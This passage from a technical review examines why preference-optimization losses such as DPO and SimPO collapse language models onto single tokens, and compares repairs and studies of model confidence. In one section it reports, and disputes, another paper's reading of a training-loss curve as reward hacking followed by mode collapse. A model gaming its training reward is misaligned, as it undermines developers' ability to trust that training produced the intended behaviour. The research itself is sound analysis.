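Adding $b$ alone to the base model's hidden states put the well token first at nearly every rejected position, more often than in the trained model. Adding only $r_t$ rarely did so. The position-specific changes apparently counteracted the collapse.

They then added $b$ at every position while an untrained base model generated text. The well token dominated the output on every held-out prompt, but random shifts of the same length produced no well. When the team removed the part of $b$ that pointed towards the well token, the model collapsed onto a different token, so blocking one bad token is not enough to prevent collapse.

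Subtracting the shift's effect from the collapsed Llama-2 model's token scores had the reverse effect. The team did this while the model answered 60 held-out prompts:

| Subtracted from the token scores | Degenerate answers | Chosen log-probability (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.37 |
| The well token's boost only | 22% | −8.73 |
| The eight largest boosts | 65% | −7.17 |
| Half of every boost | 0% | −4.70 |
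| All of every boost | 7% | −5.34 |

Removing the shift made the model write normal text again, but it still didn't use the answer format in the training data, so the training hadn't otherwise worked well.

These three tests change a model's hidden states or scores without training it, so they show what the shift does once it exists. Only the remaining test, centering, changed the training. The team subtracted the current average shift from the hidden states before scoring the rejected answers, treating that average as a constant in the gradient. After this change, boosting one token everywhere no longer lowered the rejected answers' scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, the shift kept most of its length but stopped boosting any particular token, and no well formed.

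### How far each loss pushes

According to the team, this loss caused collapse and DPO didn't because the two differ in how long they keep pushing the answers apart. A logistic loss never stops pushing completely, but once the scaled margin reaches 5, the push is down to about 1% of its starting strength. The team treats a scaled margin of 5 as the stopping point and calls the corresponding gap per token the loss's "demand".

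The ranking loss has a demand of $5/0.12$, or about 42 nats per token. SimPO with $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$ adds its target margin to the 5, so its demand is $(5+1)/2.5=2.4$. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, and the UltraFeedback answers averaged 182 tokens, so at $\beta=0.1$ its demand is $5/(0.1\times182)$, or about 0.3.

The team compared these losses on about 15,700 UltraFeedback pairs, again with a base budget of three passes. The win rate is how often Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model is Llama-2-7B, trained from its base model with LoRA.

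| Loss | Budget | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Ranking loss with reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| Ranking loss with reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO | 3× | 2.4 | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all weights | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
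| SimPO, all weights | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 2.4 | 0.52 | 30% | 13% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

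DPO did not collapse even with three times the base budget, and it won about two thirds of comparisons against a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. That opponent was easy to beat, and the dataset's own chosen answers won 96% of comparisons against it.

Adding a reference model to the ranking loss made almost no difference. A reference model changes the point from which the loss measures the gap, but the loss still keeps widening the gap until it has grown by about 42 nats per token. The reference model is therefore not what protects DPO.

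Low demand doesn't fully explain DPO's safety either. The team trained with DPO at values of $\beta$ down to 0.0003, where the demand is about 92 nats per token, but the dose stayed below 1. Only losses that average over tokens pushed the dose above 1. Li's SimPO runs on Qwen2.5 had a demand of 55 by the same formula, but the 1.5B model's mathematics score still rose. High demand seems to make a well more likely, but how the loss scores an answer, the starting checkpoint and the amount of training also matter.

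Averaging over tokens is not harmful by itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a set of openly documented chat models, compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO that averages over tokens. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used the same kind of loss on eight SFT checkpoints, with $\beta=5$ for seven of them. At $\beta=5$, the demand is 1 nat per token, compared with 42 in the ranking loss.

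### SimPO from base models and from an SFT checkpoint

With the base budget, Llama-2 trained with SimPO lost at least 90% of comparisons, even though no well formed and under 1% of its samples counted as degenerate. Its answers had become strings of unrelated words, which repetition counts don't detect because the words don't repeat. The lost probability had spread across thousands of unlikely tokens instead of collecting on one.

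The shared shift doesn't explain this kind of damage, because adding SimPO's shift to the base model left the model's text about as likely under the original base model as before. The lack of SFT doesn't fully explain it either, because DPO started from the same base model. The ranking loss with $\beta=10$ also produced this scattered text, even though its demand is only 0.5 nats per token, so a low demand may prevent a well without preserving the quality of the text.

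SimPO did raise the dose above 1 on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 when it had three times the budget and trained all the weights. At least 80% of samples then degenerated.

The team also trained the Llama-3-8B SFT checkpoint released by Meng and colleagues, using their published SimPO settings. With the base budget, the trained model won 63% of comparisons with its starting checkpoint. With three times the budget, the win rate fell to 34%, although no samples counted as degenerate.

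SFT may not be what prevented the well, because these runs also trained much less. They used batches of 128 pairs instead of 32 and a learning rate of $6\times10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. The longer run made 1,107 updates, compared with about 4,400 for the long runs from base models. Measured by updates times learning rate, the long runs from base models trained more than six times as much as the longer run from the SFT checkpoint, and even the short ones trained more than twice as much.

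The team's measurements also suggest that SFT would only delay a well. SFT widened the gap that a candidate token had to overcome by at most 22%. When the team added the collapsed Llama-3.1 run's shift to the SFT checkpoint, the dose was 1.12, compared with 1.27 in the base model.

SimPO can also damage a model after SFT without causing repetition. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO training on UltraFeedback lowered Tulu2-13B-SFT's GSM8K score from 40.56% to 29.57%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed at 75.06%. A Pythia-2.8B model trained with SFT and then SimPO on Anthropic's comparisons gave answers that averaged only 15 tokens, including one that was just "Sure!"

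### Better ranking and worse answers

Llama-2 ranked the best driving answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but the text it generated consisted of "textt". A comparison of 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback tested whether this mismatch was common. Runs that ranked more held-out pairs correctly tended to generate answers with lower reward-model scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and score was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 and −0.79 with ArmoRM.

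Most of that correlation comes from differences between training methods. The six runs with ranking accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 used DPO or included an SFT term, and all won at least 52% of comparisons. The other 11 had accuracies of 0.67 to 0.76, and none won more than 26%. Among those 11, the correlation is only about −0.26. This is a good reason not to use ranking accuracy to choose between losses, but it doesn't show that every gain in accuracy makes a model worse.

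Chen, Malladi and colleagues saw a related pattern within single DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to the reference model's. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Controlling the shift

To prevent collapse, the team combined centering with a penalty on the shift. One version of the penalty limits the shift's length, another limits the largest boost it gives to any token, and some runs used both. On the driving data, the team also added an SFT term on the best answer, which it calls an NLL term.

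The recipe prevented wells in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at budgets where each had collapsed without it. The token that gained the most received no more than 20% of the lost probability, and it was an ordinary token such as a full stop.

The team compared this with three methods that protect the probabilities of answers without controlling the shift. One was the SFT term alone. Another, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The third came from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. Their N-DPO adds a penalty for changes in the two answers' combined probability:

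$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the four approaches on Llama-2-7B and the driving data at three times the base budget.

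| Method | Lost probability going to one token | Degenerate samples | Held-out ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, limiting the largest boost | 19.8% | 6–12% | 0.95 |
| SFT term only | 70.6% | 2.0% | 0.97 |
| N-DPO | 78.1% | 18.0% | 0.96 |
| DPO-Positive | 81.4% | 24.3% | 0.96 |

None of the three alternatives prevented a well, probably because they all let rejected answers become extremely unlikely. Suppose the average token probability is 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.3 for the rejected one. If the chosen answer's average rises to 0.7, the rejected answer's average can fall almost to zero without any N-DPO penalty.

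The test settings were also difficult for N-DPO. The driving runs had demands of 12.5 to 42 nats per token, whereas Im and colleagues used $\beta=1$ or $\beta=3$, which gives a demand of 5 or 1.7. Their models were also already instruction-tuned or trained with SFT.

Training with the SFT term produced fewer degenerate samples than the recipe did, a better result than its well suggests. The team measures wells inside rejected answers, which a trained model seldom writes. With the SFT term, the well moved to positions after the end of the desired answer, where users may never see it.

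On UltraFeedback too, the SFT term accounted for most of the quality. Llama-2 won 64% of comparisons with that term alone and 65% with the full recipe. With centering and the limit on the largest boost but no SFT term, it won only 17%.

An SFT term can also do harm, and how much depends on the model. In tests by Im and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 23.66 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after plain DPO and 20.11 after DPO with an SFT term. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 18.84 before training, 21.72 after plain DPO and 4.12 after DPO with an SFT term. The last result needs checking, because the paper gives two very different scores for this model and method on the original AlpacaEval, 76.43 and 93.52.

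The recipe became less reliable in longer runs. At six times the base budget, penalizing the shift in the two OLMo models moved the lost probability to other tokens, including punctuation and early end-of-text tokens. A further penalty on $r_t$ fixed this in OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began cycling through forms of the same word instead.

### Why some models held out longer

A token's boost depends partly on the length of its output vector, so a rare token with a very long vector is easily boosted. In 13 of the models, the longest output vector belonged to a rare token. Most wells on the driving data were in the top 1% by vector length and never appeared in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, which never collapsed, the longest vectors belonged to common pieces of words.

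This fits the results, but a long vector isn't necessary for collapse. On UltraFeedback, Llama-2 collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary token, and some runs that trained all the weights collapsed onto a single space. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through ordinary words. Vector length seems to affect which token a model collapses onto more than whether it collapses.

The other proposed factor is how strongly the base model prefers its own top choices. A stronger preference takes a larger boost to overcome, so the model should take longer to collapse. But the team doesn't report whether the strength of this preference matches the order in which the 17 models collapsed. The time to collapse also depends on how fast the boost grows, which only became visible during training.

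Size doesn't explain the order. Llama-3.2-3B lasted to six times the base budget, while the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-8B both collapsed at the base budget. Model family looks more informative. None of the four Qwen2.5 models or the two OLMo models tested at the base budget collapsed, but four Llama models did. The families differ in pretraining data, tokenizers and architecture, so this pattern doesn't identify a cause.

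All the LoRA runs on the driving data also used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for some models and too low for others. Most were run with only one seed, but both extra seeds of the main Llama-2 settings collapsed onto the same token as the first run. The driving data are unusual, but the ranking loss also collapsed Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback. The other 14 models have no such check, so the order of collapse might be different on ordinary chat data.

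## Starting confidence and what DPO does to it

*ECHO* suggests that a model with a stronger preference for its own top choices should take longer to collapse. A study of medical questions cites strong starting preferences as the reason DPO did worse than SFT on two models, and a study of a Portuguese model cites them as the reason DPO changed nothing. Neither study measured those preferences. Another study did measure starting confidence, but its results don't show that confidence predicts what DPO will do.

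### Medical questions with random wrong answers

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained three models on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. The models had to write out the answer instead of giving its letter. Each preference pair had the correct answer as the chosen response and a random one of the three wrong options as the rejected response. The DPO runs used LoRA, $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 2,000 steps. The table shows scores on 500 unseen questions. Token F1 measures how much the words of a response overlap with those of the correct answer.

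| Model | Exact match, untrained | SFT | DPO | Token F1, untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

On exact match, DPO scored 8 points below SFT on Phi-3-mini and 14.5 below on Qwen2.5, but 7 above on Llama-3.2. Tanna and Jindal argue that random wrong answers are of little use in training a model with a strong prior, meaning one that already puts high probability on a particular answer, but help when the prior is weak.

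They did not measure the strength of any model's prior. The closest figure is the exact-match score before training, which was lowest for Llama. But that score measures accuracy, and a model can be unsure of a right answer or certain of a wrong one. Llama was also the smallest model, so size fits the pattern equally well. With only three models, even an irrelevant property has a one in three chance of putting Llama last.

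The pattern also depends on the metric. Tanna and Jindal's main measure is token F1, by which SFT beat DPO on all three models. The reported scores are also inconsistent with the metrics' definitions. A response that matches the answer exactly has a token F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the exact-match rate, yet after DPO Llama had an exact-match rate of 0.640 and an average F1 of 0.113. Perhaps "exact match" counted responses that contained the answer somewhere, which would favour long responses.

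It isn't clear that DPO harmed any of these models, because Tanna and Jindal don't say whether it started from the original model or from the SFT checkpoint. If it started from the original, it raised exact match on all three models, by 4 to 23.5 points, but helped two of them less than SFT did. If it started from the SFT checkpoint, it undid much of what Phi and Qwen had learned from SFT. Each DPO score also comes from a single run.

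DPO may harm confident models because a model that is sure of the right answer gives the wrong options little probability, and the squeezing effect is worst when training pushes down unlikely answers. But Tanna and Jindal don't report those probabilities, and exam writers make wrong options tempting, so the rejected answers may not have been very unlikely.

Tanna and Jindal's other evidence is the training loss, which fell to 0.066 for Phi and 0.030 for Qwen near step 400 and then rose to a plateau. They interpret this as reward hacking followed by mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety. At $\beta=0.1$, those losses correspond to margins of about 27 and 35 nats, which show only that the models had learned to distinguish the two answers. Tanna and Jindal print no sampled answers that would show a collapse.

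### Entropy and confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured confidence directly. They asked models 22,267 factual questions from two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and recorded the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats when two tokens have half each. In general, an entropy of $H$ nats represents as much uncertainty as an even split among $e^H$ tokens, which is about 2.5 tokens at 0.9 nats and about 5 at 1.65.

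A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Huang and colleagues also recorded the gap in log-probability, in nats, between the two most likely choices for the first token. They call this gap a margin, but it involves no preference pair, so "top-token lead" is a clearer name.

Across five pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base model. That comparison covers all of post-training. The counts also vary between tables, with the tuned Qwen3-8B making 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another on the same number of questions.

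To study preference training by itself, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training | Confident errors | Accuracy | Entropy | Top-token lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.907 | 3.61 |
| DPO, one pass | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.796 | 3.92 |
| SimPO, one pass | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.986 | 3.80 |
| DPO, ten passes | 2,138 | 42.9% | 0.521 | 4.51 |

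One pass of DPO had little effect. Ten passes added about 500 confident errors and lowered accuracy by 5 points, though MMLU fell by less than 1 point. After one pass, the model made slightly more confident errors than before training at $\beta=0.05$ (1,701) and slightly fewer at $\beta=0.2$ (1,595).

SimPO did more damage than DPO in one pass. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that a reference model stabilizes training, but they don't report SimPO's $\beta$. If they kept the 0.1 they used for DPO, their $\gamma$ of 1 would set a target margin of 10 nats per token, twice the target in Li's SimPO runs on Qwen2.5.

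SimPO also raised average entropy while confident errors increased. A model can become less certain on average and still be certain of more wrong answers, so average entropy is a poor substitute for counting confident errors.

### Did higher entropy protect Qwen3?

The claim that starting entropy matters rests on two other models. A Llama-3.1 SFT checkpoint made 102 confident errors after one pass of DPO and 132 after two, while its top-token lead grew from 1.77 to 1.86. Qwen3-8B started with an entropy of 1.65, which Huang and colleagues call high, and its lead stayed near 2.20. They treat it as a control case without runaway growth.

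The increase from 102 to 132 doesn't include the effect of the first pass, because Huang and colleagues don't report a count for the Llama checkpoint before DPO under the same test conditions. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same checkpoint made 258 confident errors before DPO, with an entropy of 2.82. By that figure, Llama started out less certain than Qwen3 and should have been the safer model. But in the main test, Llama's entropy after one pass was 1.48, so the two models may have started at similar levels.

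The reporting adds to the doubt. One table lists the 102 errors under Llama-3 with 48.2% accuracy, and another lists them under Llama-3.1 with 54.2%. Huang and colleagues give no error counts for Qwen3.

Their theory also implies the opposite. They argue that if a preference pair is about a fact the reference model doesn't know, so that its entropy is close to the maximum, DPO will increase the model's confidence without limit. High entropy would then be dangerous, yet it is supposed to be what keeps Qwen3 safe. The argument also concerns pairs about the unknown fact itself, whereas the training pairs were general chat, with only one overlapping test question. A further step is needed to explain why widening the margins on those pairs makes a model surer of its trivia answers.

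Huang and colleagues tested public checkpoints before and after DPO, and their results are better evidence that low entropy is a warning sign. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint had an entropy of 1.98, and DPO raised its confident errors from 13 to 655. The Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint was less certain, with an entropy of 2.82, and its confident errors rose much less, from 258 to 621.

Much of that difference comes from answer length. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint replied in sentences of about 11 tokens. Ordinary words in those sentences, such as "the", seldom reach a probability of 0.95, so they pull the average down. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the checkpoint made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than its base model. The two checkpoints also differ in model family and preference data.

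### Manacá-1B learned the pairs and kept complying

A model can also fit its preference pairs without changing its behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests.

The first attempt used off-policy pairs and over-optimized the model without improving safety. The third trained a newer version of the model on about 28,400 ready-made pairs and a second public dataset, and it also failed. Menezes and colleagues give few details about either attempt. The near-perfect training accuracy comes from the second attempt, in which the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the model's own harmful reply.

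| Second attempt | Updates | Change in chosen answer, times $\beta$ | Scaled margin | Training accuracy | Held-out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 24 | about 0 | 0.006 | 0.56 | no effect |
| Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 1.0 | 0 of 16 |

Menezes and colleagues call the second round's margin perfect and conclude that the model's prior toward complying was too strong for a small dataset to change. They didn't measure that prior, but their figures show how it could have this effect.

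If the logged values include $\beta=0.1$, as they usually do, the refusals gained 8.5 nats and the harmful replies lost only 1.8. A refusal that started at −60 nats would then end at −51.5, and a harmful reply that started at −40 would end at −41.8. The margin would be 10.3 nats, so the pair would count as correct, but the harmful reply would still be about 16,000 times more likely than the refusal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found the same problem in DPO more generally.

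A scaled margin of 1.03 corresponds to a loss of 0.31, which is still well above zero. Menezes and colleagues also point out that the first token largely decides whether a model refuses. Much of the gain could have come from later words in the refusals, which the model never reaches if it begins by complying.

SFT changed the prior. Training on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, raised the refusal rate on 218 harmful requests from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The resulting model also refused 9.2% of 184 requests it should have answered.

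This explanation would be the easiest to check of those in this section that rely on a strong prior. Comparing the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply before training would show how large a margin DPO had to reverse.

### Longer pretraining

A model's fragility might instead depend on how long its developers pretrained it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compares fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving with more data, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a single unsuitable rate can't explain the drop.

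None of these experiments used preference optimization. Springer and colleagues included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons among their datasets, but they trained only on the chosen answers, which is SFT. They left reinforcement learning to later work. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Overtraining sets in when this damage grows faster than the base model improves. For example, if extra pretraining raises the base model's score by 1 point but increases the drop from fine-tuning from 2 points to 4, the fine-tuned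 model scores 1 point lower than it would have without the extra pretraining.

Later work has mostly supported the effect but questioned whether the number of tokens causes it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on GSM8K. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the way developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining.

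Their explanation involves sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around a model's weights. They estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed steady until the rate began to drop, then rose steeply. The amount SmolLM3 forgot during SFT jumped at the same point.

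Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational. The learning-rate explanation also can't easily account for Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero but still became more sensitive with more tokens. But a longer run makes more updates at low learning rates, so the two explanations may overlap.

How fine-tuning begins also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an abrupt switch from pretraining to instruction tuning with a gradual one on OLMo-1B checkpoints. The gradual switch reduced the damage from overtraining, and so did mixing pretraining text into the instruction data throughout.

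Pretraining length doesn't explain the collapses under *ECHO*'s ranking loss. Springer and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. Yet Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, both collapsed at the lowest training budget.

Sharpness could still affect DPO through the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that starting from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate. If this also holds for preference training, the same rate would act more strongly on sharper models. That might be why the same SimPO learning rate hurt Llama-3 but not Gemma 2, but nobody has compared the sharpness of those two checkpoints.

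### Do the results fit one account?

DPO made the medical models worse but left the Portuguese model, Manacá, unchanged. The claim that a strong prior makes DPO fail is too vague to explain even these two results. The amount of training may explain the difference better. Measured by updates times learning rate, the medical runs trained about 130 times as much as Manacá's second attempt, so Manacá may only show what happens when a run stops too early.

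A more specific account would separate two properties of the starting checkpoint. The log-probability gap between the rejected and chosen answers determines how much training the model needs before it changes its answer. The sensitivity of the weights determines how much the model loses during that training. A model with a large gap and sensitive weights would need a long run that would break it. This fits Manacá's unchanged answers and the SFT results on overtraining, but no study here measured both properties before DPO, and entropy on trivia questions measures neither.

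The comparisons also vary too many factors at once. The three medical models differ in size, pretraining data and earlier tuning, and so do Huang and colleagues' Llama and Qwen3 models. Springer and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by using checkpoints from a single pretraining run. An obvious next step would be to train those checkpoints with DPO on the same set of preference pairs.

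Researchers could vary confidence even more cleanly by dividing all of a model's token scores by a constant. This changes the model's entropy but not the ranking of its tokens, so what it has learned stays the same. They could then run DPO with the same pairs on several copies of one checkpoint, each scaled by a different constant. Rescaling also changes the size of the gradients, so they would need to tune the learning rate for each copy.

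## Repairs and warning signs

Developers can't yet tell from a checkpoint's confidence whether DPO will damage it, so they change the loss to prevent damage and watch for signs of it during training. Earlier sections covered four repairs: filtering pairs by CHES score, reward calibration, SFT on both answers before DPO, and controlling the shift in hidden states that all answers share. Simpler changes to the loss mostly succeed in keeping the chosen answer likely, but the resulting models are often no better than ones trained with plain DPO.

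### DPO-Positive

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, an early attempt to stop DPO from lowering the chosen answer's probability. They had found that this tends to happen when the two answers differ by only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one number. After that number, both solutions continue with the same words. DPO makes those words less likely in the rejected solution, and because the two contexts are similar, they can become less likely in the chosen one too. But a small edit distance is not a general warning sign, since it did not identify the harmful pairs when Razin and colleagues tested it on chat data.

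Write $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ for the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities relative to the reference model. DPO's loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r))$. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_c))\big)$$

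According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used $\lambda$ values from 5 to 500. Each nat that the chosen answer loses cancels the benefit of a 6-nat fall in the rejected answer at $\lambda=5$, and of a 501-nat fall at $\lambda=500$.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that this penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability is close to zero. That is true of the raw probability, but long answers always have tiny probabilities, and the penalty grows steadily with every nat of log-probability lost. The paper's more serious objection is that the ideal solution still gives the rejected answer zero probability. DPO-Positive doesn't limit how far that answer's probability falls, which is probably why it didn't prevent a vocabulary well in *ECHO*'s runs.

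### A likelihood term on the chosen answer

Developers can also add the SFT term mentioned in earlier sections, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. *AIPO* (2024) divides it by the length of the answer. With a weight $\alpha$, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The NLL term's push doesn't fade as the margin grows, unlike DPO's. For a 100-token answer with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO initially pushes the chosen answer up with a strength of 0.05, and the NLL term adds 0.01. Once the margin reaches 40 nats, DPO's push has shrunk to 0.0018, so the NLL term is over five times as strong. The NLL term therefore matters mainly later in training, when DPO barely pushes the chosen answer up.

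The term has worked well on mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the chosen answers' log-probability fell during plain DPO on GSM8K, especially after SFT on those same answers, and rose when the loss included the term. Over several rounds of training, Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. Much of that gain could come from the repeated rounds, but the first round alone beat standard DPO on the same pairs, which is better evidence for the term.

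In the *AIPO* experiments, a model trained with a modified DPO loss improved even though the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell. The developers added the NLL term as a precaution. The term also has a drawback for some models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct in the tests by Im and colleagues.

### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected answer instead. They multiply that answer's change by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

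$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c-f\,\Delta_r)\big)$$

Dutulescu and colleagues' simplest repair for Olmo 3 used almost the same method, with $f=0.489$. In terms of gradient entanglement, the chosen answer now loses probability only if $\rho R>1/f$. Setting $f=0.95$ therefore raises the threshold only slightly, to 1.05.

Yang and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench:

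| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f=0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 versions tested beat DPO on Llama, and three did on Qwen. The best versions gained 0.23 and 0.17 points, but the best of 16 runs would probably look better than a single DPO run even if the method had no effect. A small $f$ also lowers the share of test pairs with a positive margin, and at $f=0.5$ both models lost much of what DPO had gained.

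The effect on the chosen answers was much larger than the effect on quality. At $f=0.95$, the model's perplexity on UltraFeedback's chosen answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. Yang and colleagues don't say which model they measured, but neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at this setting. They also report higher win rates than DPO's, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

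When $f$ was raised only slightly above 1, to 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests this happened because training could then reduce the loss just by making everything in the dataset less likely. If both answers lose 100 nats, DPO's margin doesn't change, but at $f=1.05$ and $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.474. UltraFeedback contains a pair in which both answers are "Female." This pair has no effect under plain DPO, but $f=1.05$ makes the shared answer less likely and $f=0.95$ makes it more likely.

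### SquaredPO

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues introduced SquaredPO in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO derives its loss from a problem that includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and SquaredPO changes that penalty. If $q$ is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL penalty uses the function $q\log q$, which is lowest at $q=0.37$. A model can therefore reduce a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset by making those answers less likely. Pipano and colleagues prove that restricting the penalty to those answers leads to the same loss as the original problem.

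SquaredPO uses $(\log q)^2/2$ instead, which is lowest at $q=1$, where the answer's probability hasn't changed. The resulting loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{q_c}\log q_c-\frac{\beta}{q_r}\log q_r\right)$$

The proof shows that a penalty needs its lowest point at 1 or above to avoid displacement, but not that this is enough.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes, using LoRA and $\beta=0.01$. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell during the first pass of DPO, 99.63% kept falling in every later pass. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% with DPO and 1.64% with SquaredPO. The decline under DPO was therefore much less persistent in the Qwen run, which used different data as well as a different model.

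The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained Llama model's summaries to the untrained model's. A third loss, χPO, has a penalty whose lowest point lies between those of the other two losses.

| Loss | Penalty lowest at $q=$ | One pass | Two passes | Four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
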